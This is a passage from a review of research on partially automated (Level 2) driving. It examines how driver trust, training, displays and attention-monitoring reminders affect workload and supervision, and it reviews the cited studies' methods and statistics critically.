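| More unrelated activities with them on | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Uncomfortable using them without monitoring closely | 3.70 | 3.30 |
| "Totally focused on the road" even with them on | 3.90 | 4.10 |

All of these trends were statistically significant except the fall in anxiety. As trust grew, drivers reported doing more unrelated activities and feeling less need to monitor the system closely, yet they also reported becoming more focused on the road. These answers are hard to reconcile. Perhaps drivers learned when they could safely do something else, or perhaps people just like to describe themselves as "totally focused on the road". Videos of their commutes showed little sign that the automation itself was distracting them.

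Their answers at the end of the study were just as mixed. Of 29 drivers, 69% said their minds tended to wander with the system on, and the same share said they would not feel comfortable using it without monitoring it closely. Fifty-five percent said they would rely on it heavily if they were tired or distracted, which is when they would be least fit to supervise it.

In a study by Strayer and colleagues, drivers' trust in automation beforehand was not significantly related to feeling less stressed by the end (a correlation of 0.26), although the researchers had expected drivers with more trust to enjoy automation more. Drivers who had expected the system to be useful did report less stress (0.56). With only 30 people, the true correlation for trust could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, so these results don't show that trust is unimportant.

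Strayer and colleagues suggest that people interpret their experiences to fit what they already believe. If so, some of the reported relief comes from expecting relief. But drivers with long, tedious commutes might have correctly predicted that the system would help them, which would produce the same correlation.

### Who is driving after the driver steps in?

Trust also depends on knowing what the car will do next. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, asked 838 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, to imagine braking, steering or accelerating while using Level 2 automation. For each action, they said whether the driver or the car would mainly control speed, distance and steering afterwards. Only 229 had used both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance, so the answers mostly show what new users would expect.

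| Share who thought the driver would be in control | Speed | Distance | Steering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After braking | 87% | 85% | 77% |
| After turning the wheel | 46% | 47% | 94% |
| After pressing the accelerator | 86% | 73% | 44% |

The researchers compared these answers with the owner's manuals of cars from nine brands. In all nine, braking switched off adaptive cruise control, as most respondents expected. Turning the wheel never switched it off, but nearly half thought it would. Very few chose "I don't know", so respondents seem to have been confident even when they were wrong.

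Some of these mistakes could make driving harder, and others are dangerous. A driver who steers around debris and thinks she now controls the speed may brake when the car was about to slow down anyway. A driver who brakes may wrongly expect the car to keep steering. Braking switched off the steering support in five of the nine brands, and 23% of respondents expected the car to keep steering in that situation. Most of them would probably notice in time, since more than 99% of respondents said they would keep their hands on the wheel.

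The question of who was "mainly" in control was not entirely fair, because some systems only assist with steering while the driver keeps her hands on the wheel. With such a system on, "the driver" could be a reasonable answer. The differences between brands are real, however, so someone who has learned how far to trust one car may misjudge the next.

Drivers can also feel that they are fighting the car when they step in. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, had 24 people in a simulator correct automatic steering that was heading for a collision with a motorcycle. The drivers felt less in control when the steering resisted them or seemed to conflict with their intentions, while gentle guidance that matched their intentions helped. The experiment was small and the steering was deliberately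 crude, but having to fight the wheel is an understandable reason to leave the system off.

### Feeling relieved without supervising safely

A simulator experiment shows how drivers can feel relieved while supervising less well. For *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* (2021), Zhang, Ma and colleagues recruited drivers in Dalian, China, who had never used an automated car. They divided 48 of them into high-trust and low-trust groups by questionnaire. The simulated car drove along a monotonous highway for 30 minutes while a tablet in the middle of the steering wheel showed a variety show or the news. A picture of a pedestrian appeared every 20 to 100 seconds, and the drivers had to brake each time.

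Afterwards, the high-trust group rated their workload lower on the NASA-TLX. On its ten-point scales, they rated mental demand at 3.8 and effort at 4.0, while the low-trust group rated both at 5.6. Their average across all six scales was also lower, though by less (4.2 compared with 4.9).

But the high-trust drivers also spent more time watching the videos, braked more slowly and missed more pedestrians. If the only difference had been that they were less nervous, they should have spotted the pedestrians just as well, so some of their relief probably came from supervising less.

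The evidence that the high-trust drivers looked at the road less is weaker. In the first ten minutes, they spent 27% less time looking ahead than the low-trust group. The paper calls this difference significant, although its *p*-value was .060. Over the whole drive, the difference was not significant. The gap in missed pedestrians had also disappeared by the last ten minutes. The two groups' trust scores had grown closer by the end, so the low-trust drivers may have started to relax too.

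The experiment had no manual drive for comparison, so it can't show whether either group found automation easier than driving. It also gave drivers a video to watch, when they would normally have had to find their own distraction. And because Zhang and colleagues measured trust instead of changing it, the high-trust drivers may have been more easygoing people who would have watched more of the video in any car. Experiments that change drivers' expectations before the drive are a better test of whether trust itself causes the difference in viewing.

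## Trials of training, displays and driver monitoring

Carmakers can use training, displays or warnings to try to correct drivers' beliefs about a Level 2 system. Any of these could lower workload, improve supervision or bring trust closer to what the system can do, but improving one of these outcomes may worsen another. For example, a driver who learns that lane centring can handle most bends may worry less about the next bend but also watch it less.

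### Telling drivers the truth, or not

*Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) reports an experiment for NHTSA that varied what 96 people expected of a car separately from what the car could do. The researchers modified an Infiniti Q50 so that its automatic steering had a good setting and a poor one. The car stayed centred and took most bends on the good setting, but drifted from side to side and could not take bends without help on the poor one. The adaptive cruise control was the same in both.

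Before driving, participants watched a presentation and got a tour of the car, much as they might at a dealership. Half were told that they might need to intervene in rare circumstances, and half that they would probably need to intervene. The first group also heard that the steering would help "reduce fatigue". In each group, 24 people then drove a car that matched the description and 24 drove one that didn't. The researchers measured neither fatigue nor workload, so the experiment can't show whether people who expected relief got it.

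Participants drove for about 45 minutes on public roads, then made 12 runs on a test track, during which they texted, watched a video or just drove. On the seventh run, either the car drifted out of its lane or the vehicle ahead swerved away to reveal a slow vehicle.

The optimistic training led drivers to take their hands off the wheel more on public roads, whichever setting the car was on (odds ratio 3.1, 95% interval 1.0 to 9.3, *p* = .048). Russell and colleagues describe this as three times as likely, but an odds ratio overstates the difference in likelihood when the behaviour is common. If 30% of drivers with the cautious training had their hands off, an odds ratio of 3.1 would mean 57% with the optimistic training. The effect is also fragile. Drivers kept their hands on throughout in 66 of the public-road clips after cautious training and 63 after optimistic training, so the training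 can't have made much difference to whether they let go at all.

Training did not significantly change where drivers looked on public roads. On the track, drivers of the capable car looked away from the road more if they had heard in training how capable it was. The difference was 6.4 percentage points, or about one extra second in every 15. The optimistic training had no significant effect on drivers of the poor car, perhaps because they could see it drifting.

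Neither the training nor the car's capability significantly affected how quickly drivers dealt with the surprise. In 13 cases, drivers had not reacted when the experimenter stepped in after six seconds. Some drivers who were looking at the slow vehicle didn't brake because they wanted to "see what the car would do".

Trust in the steering rose by an average of 0.9 points on a seven-point scale during the session. Trust did not differ significantly by training or steering capability, so people whose car wandered in its lane seem to have trusted it roughly as much as people whose car steered well. With 24 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but there is little sign that accurate training produced well-calibrated trust.

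The surprise changed behaviour more broadly than the training did. Afterwards, drivers looked away less, especially while watching videos (8 points less), and the odds of having their hands off the wheel halved. These changes occurred even though the researchers had told drivers to expect no more planned surprises, but trust ratings did not change significantly. Every participant experienced a surprise, so there was no comparison group, and practice on the track could explain part of the change. In other studies, however, drivers have tended to become less watchful with time.

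The best hint that wrong information adds work comes from a 2013 simulator experiment by Beggiato and Krems, which Russell and colleagues describe. Each driver read a description of adaptive cruise control that was correct, left out possible failures, or included problems that would never occur. Drivers with incorrect information eventually learned how the system behaved, but this took more mental effort, and they trusted and accepted the system less than drivers who had the right information from the start. The experiment involved only Level 1 automation, so the effect at Level 2 is unknown.

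### A display can save effort or add to it

Training happens once, but a driver has to know the system's state throughout the drive. With a good display, she doesn't have to guess whether lane centring is on or whether it will handle the next bend. She still has to notice the display, interpret it and decide whether to believe it, often just when she needs to watch the road. The display saves effort only if this is easier than guessing.

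Russell and colleagues mention an experiment by Banks and Stanton on a simulated highway, in which the display left drivers unsure whether the automation was on. Drivers rated their workload higher with automation than without it, and nearly a quarter failed to take back control when prompted. The confusion may explain the higher workload, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* reports a test of a more informative design. About 40 people aged 39 to 65 drove a simulator in three sessions over three weeks. One group had a basic display that showed only which systems were on. The other group had a cloud on the instrument panel that turned yellow and then red as the automation approached its limits, along with a short text, such as an instruction to slow down for a sharp bend. Two falling notes meant the driver had to steer, and three meant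 the driver had to control the speed as well. The steering wheel also stiffened when the automation was on and vibrated when the automation stopped steering.

Drivers with the richer display rated their workload higher. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, their average was 36, compared with 27 for the basic display (*p* = .012). Workload fell by about 8 points in both groups between the first and last sessions. The researchers had expected the gap between the groups to narrow, but it did not narrow significantly. The nine-point gap is about twice the reduction in workload from Level 2 estimated from Vasta and Biondi's pooled ratings, if the standard deviation is 20 points. The gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary motorway, because the simulated drive included a bend, a traffic jam, fog or missing lane markings every 90 seconds.

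The effects on supervision were mixed. Before the automation stopped steering in bends and on roads with missing markings, the group with the richer display looked at the instrument panel more. The researchers regard this as appropriate attention because the panel showed what was about to happen, but it also took drivers' eyes off the road. The paper's figures for bends are inconsistent, with the share of looking time spent on the panel given as 10% in the text and over 40% in a table.

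After the automation stopped steering, the richer display helped drivers stay near the centre of the lane only in fog, where they averaged about 0.3 metres off centre, compared with 0.43 metres with the basic display. These drivers had not looked at the panel any more than the others. The researchers suspect that they noticed the coloured cloud in their peripheral vision, and that the text helped drivers learn about the system but not steer. That is plausible, but the sounds and vibrations could also explain the result, because the experiment tested all these features together.

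Drivers with the richer display knew more about two limits of the automation, in bends and in traffic jams. They were no better at knowing which system would switch off, which a driver needs to know to avoid mode confusion. Their trust rose by a median of one point on a ten-point scale over the three weeks, while the other group's did not rise. The researchers had predicted this increase and counted it as a success, but higher trust is not always better calibrated. The drivers with the richer display also mostly drove no better after the automation stopped steering.

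### Reminders before attention slips

A reminder can also encourage drivers to keep watching without telling them anything new about the system. In *How to Keep Drivers Attentive during Level 2 Automation?*, Hecht, Zhou and Bengler (2022) had 32 people spend 45 minutes in a city driving simulator that switched between Level 2 and a higher level that needed no supervision. During Level 2, some saw a short message with an emoticon on the windscreen display every three minutes. Some messages stressed safety, and others pointed out that the driver would be free to do other things later.

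Drivers who received no messages watched the road less and did more non-driving tasks as time went on, while those who received messages did not change. The messages had no detectable effect on workload ratings, although a modest effect could easily have gone undetected in a group this small. When the car began without warning to follow a line of tar off its proper path, about seven seconds before it would hit a parked car, drivers who had received messages were no better at stepping in.

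*How to Keep Drivers Attentive during Level 2 Automation?* reports that 30 of the 32 drivers knew they had to monitor the system continuously, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain why drivers stopped watching. When asked why they had done other things, drivers without messages most often cited over-reliance (eight mentions, compared with one among those with messages), followed by boredom and fatigue. More training about the driver's duty would probably not have helped these people much.

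### How cars detect inattention

Hecht and colleagues' messages appeared on a timer, whether or not drivers needed them. Production cars instead monitor drivers for signs of inattention. Some measure force on the steering wheel, so the driver has to turn it slightly to show that she is there. Others detect the touch of a hand or use a camera to track her eyes or head, but none of these methods can detect whether she is thinking about the road.

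A false alarm adds a task for a driver who is already supervising the system. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, give figures from the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which drivers learned the timing of Autopilot's reminders. The 14 drivers were new to partial automation and had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers by checking for force on the wheel, not by using the cabin camera. Its reminders began with an icon, text and a flashing blue light, then added sounds. Finally, Autopilot slowed the car and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

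The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, or one every 3.2 miles. At 60 mph, that is about one every three minutes, though the number varied widely between drivers. Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel before 52% of the first-stage reminders for which the video showed their hands. They therefore often had to show that they were holding the wheel when they already were, at least loosely.

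Drivers dismissed each reminder with little effort, usually by nudging the wheel, sometimes with a knee, or by turning a control on it. But the first stage was silent and appeared on the central touchscreen, so a driver who wanted to avoid the sounds had to keep glancing away from the road. This might explain some of the touchscreen glances that Biondi and Jajo recorded in Ontario.

The reminders changed drivers' behaviour. Over the month, first-stage reminders became more frequent, but the rate of escalated ones fell by 64% as drivers responded sooner. Drivers also came to spend much more of the time around first-stage reminders with their hands off the wheel. Mueller and colleagues see these changes as evidence that safeguards can shape behaviour, but the drivers learned to satisfy the sensor, which is only partly the same as learning to supervise. Four drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts,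 and one of them for 12, so losing the system for the rest of a trip did not quickly deter everyone.

### Do warnings add to the load?

Mueller and colleagues did not measure workload, but a short conference paper by Koniakowsky and others (2024), *From Warnings to Workload*, examines how warnings from driver monitoring affect drivers' reported workload. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, cite it when they say that warning systems may increase workload. The size of any increase matters, because a small one could be worth accepting for better supervision.

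Better detection may not make warnings less burdensome. *TriDrive* (2026) describes a research system that takes account of the driver, the car and the road together. The paper also reports a small trial that compared it with the driver monitor in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Of the 12 people who rated the timing of both systems' warnings, eight preferred TriDrive's and the other four rated them equally. Some participants said openpilot's warnings came late or not at all. But six of 12 found TriDrive more annoying, and nobody found it less annoying. Some complained that its warnings were frequent or loud, or had no obvious cause.

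Annoyance probably contributes to the frustration score on the NASA-TLX, though it isn't the same as workload. It also matters if it leads drivers to switch the system off. The Department for Transport's review recommends monitoring drivers through physiological signals, which might reveal strain that a camera would miss. But a monitoring system no more accurate than the wristband software that Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues tested would give many unnecessary warnings.

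Halin and colleagues propose adjusting the automation instead of repeatedly correcting the driver. They would score how much of the driving the driver and the car are each unable to do, from 0 to 1, and add the two scores. If the driver scores 0.5 and the car 0.3, the total is 0.8, so they have spare capacity between them and the driver could rest a little. If the total is above 1, they could not manage all the driving together, and the car might need to stop. This could offer real relief, but the system would no longer be Level 2. The sum also assumes that the driver and the car cooperate perfectly, whereas in practice an inattentive driver and a car with a blind spot could miss the same pedestrian. The proposal is still a framework, and nobody has yet worked out how to measure the scores reliably.

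| Measure | Workload | Supervision | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic training (Russell and colleagues) | Not measured | Hands off more; eyes off the road more in the capable car; same response to surprises | No significant effect |
| Display of the system's limits (*Multimodal interface and reliability displays*) | Higher | More looks at the instruments; better steering only in fog | Rose more; calibration unclear |
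| Timed messages (Hecht and colleagues) | No detectable effect | Steadier watching; same response to a fault | Not measured |
| Steering-force reminders (Mueller and colleagues) | Not measured | Fewer escalated reminders, more first-stage ones | Not measured |
| More sensitive monitoring (*TriDrive*) | Not measured, but more annoying for some | Better-timed warnings, according to drivers | Not measured |

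### What buyers should hear

Russell and colleagues recommend describing systems to drivers as accurately as possible, and the Department for Transport calls for better driver education and training. But in the training experiment, among people with the capable car, those who had heard the truth about it looked away from the road more than those who had heard that it was worse than it was. If supervision were the only concern, this result would favor describing systems as less capable than they are.

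Underselling the automation can push trust too low, and Beggiato and Krems's results suggest that unlearning false information takes effort. Drivers will also soon discover that the warnings were exaggerated, and may then take real ones less seriously. Accurate training is probably better for trust and relief, but carmakers would need another way to keep drivers' eyes on the road.

Advertising is harder to assess, because none of these trials tested it. Russell and colleagues point to news articles that called Autopilot "self-driving" and to an online video of a driver playing cards with the system on. The participants in their study got a single briefing from researchers, in a setting that resembled official training, so people might give less weight to an advertisement or a stranger's video. But buyers may see such material for months before they drive the car. A useful trial would show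 people real advertisements, with and without a plain statement that they must keep supervising, and then measure their workload, glances and trust over several weeks of driving.
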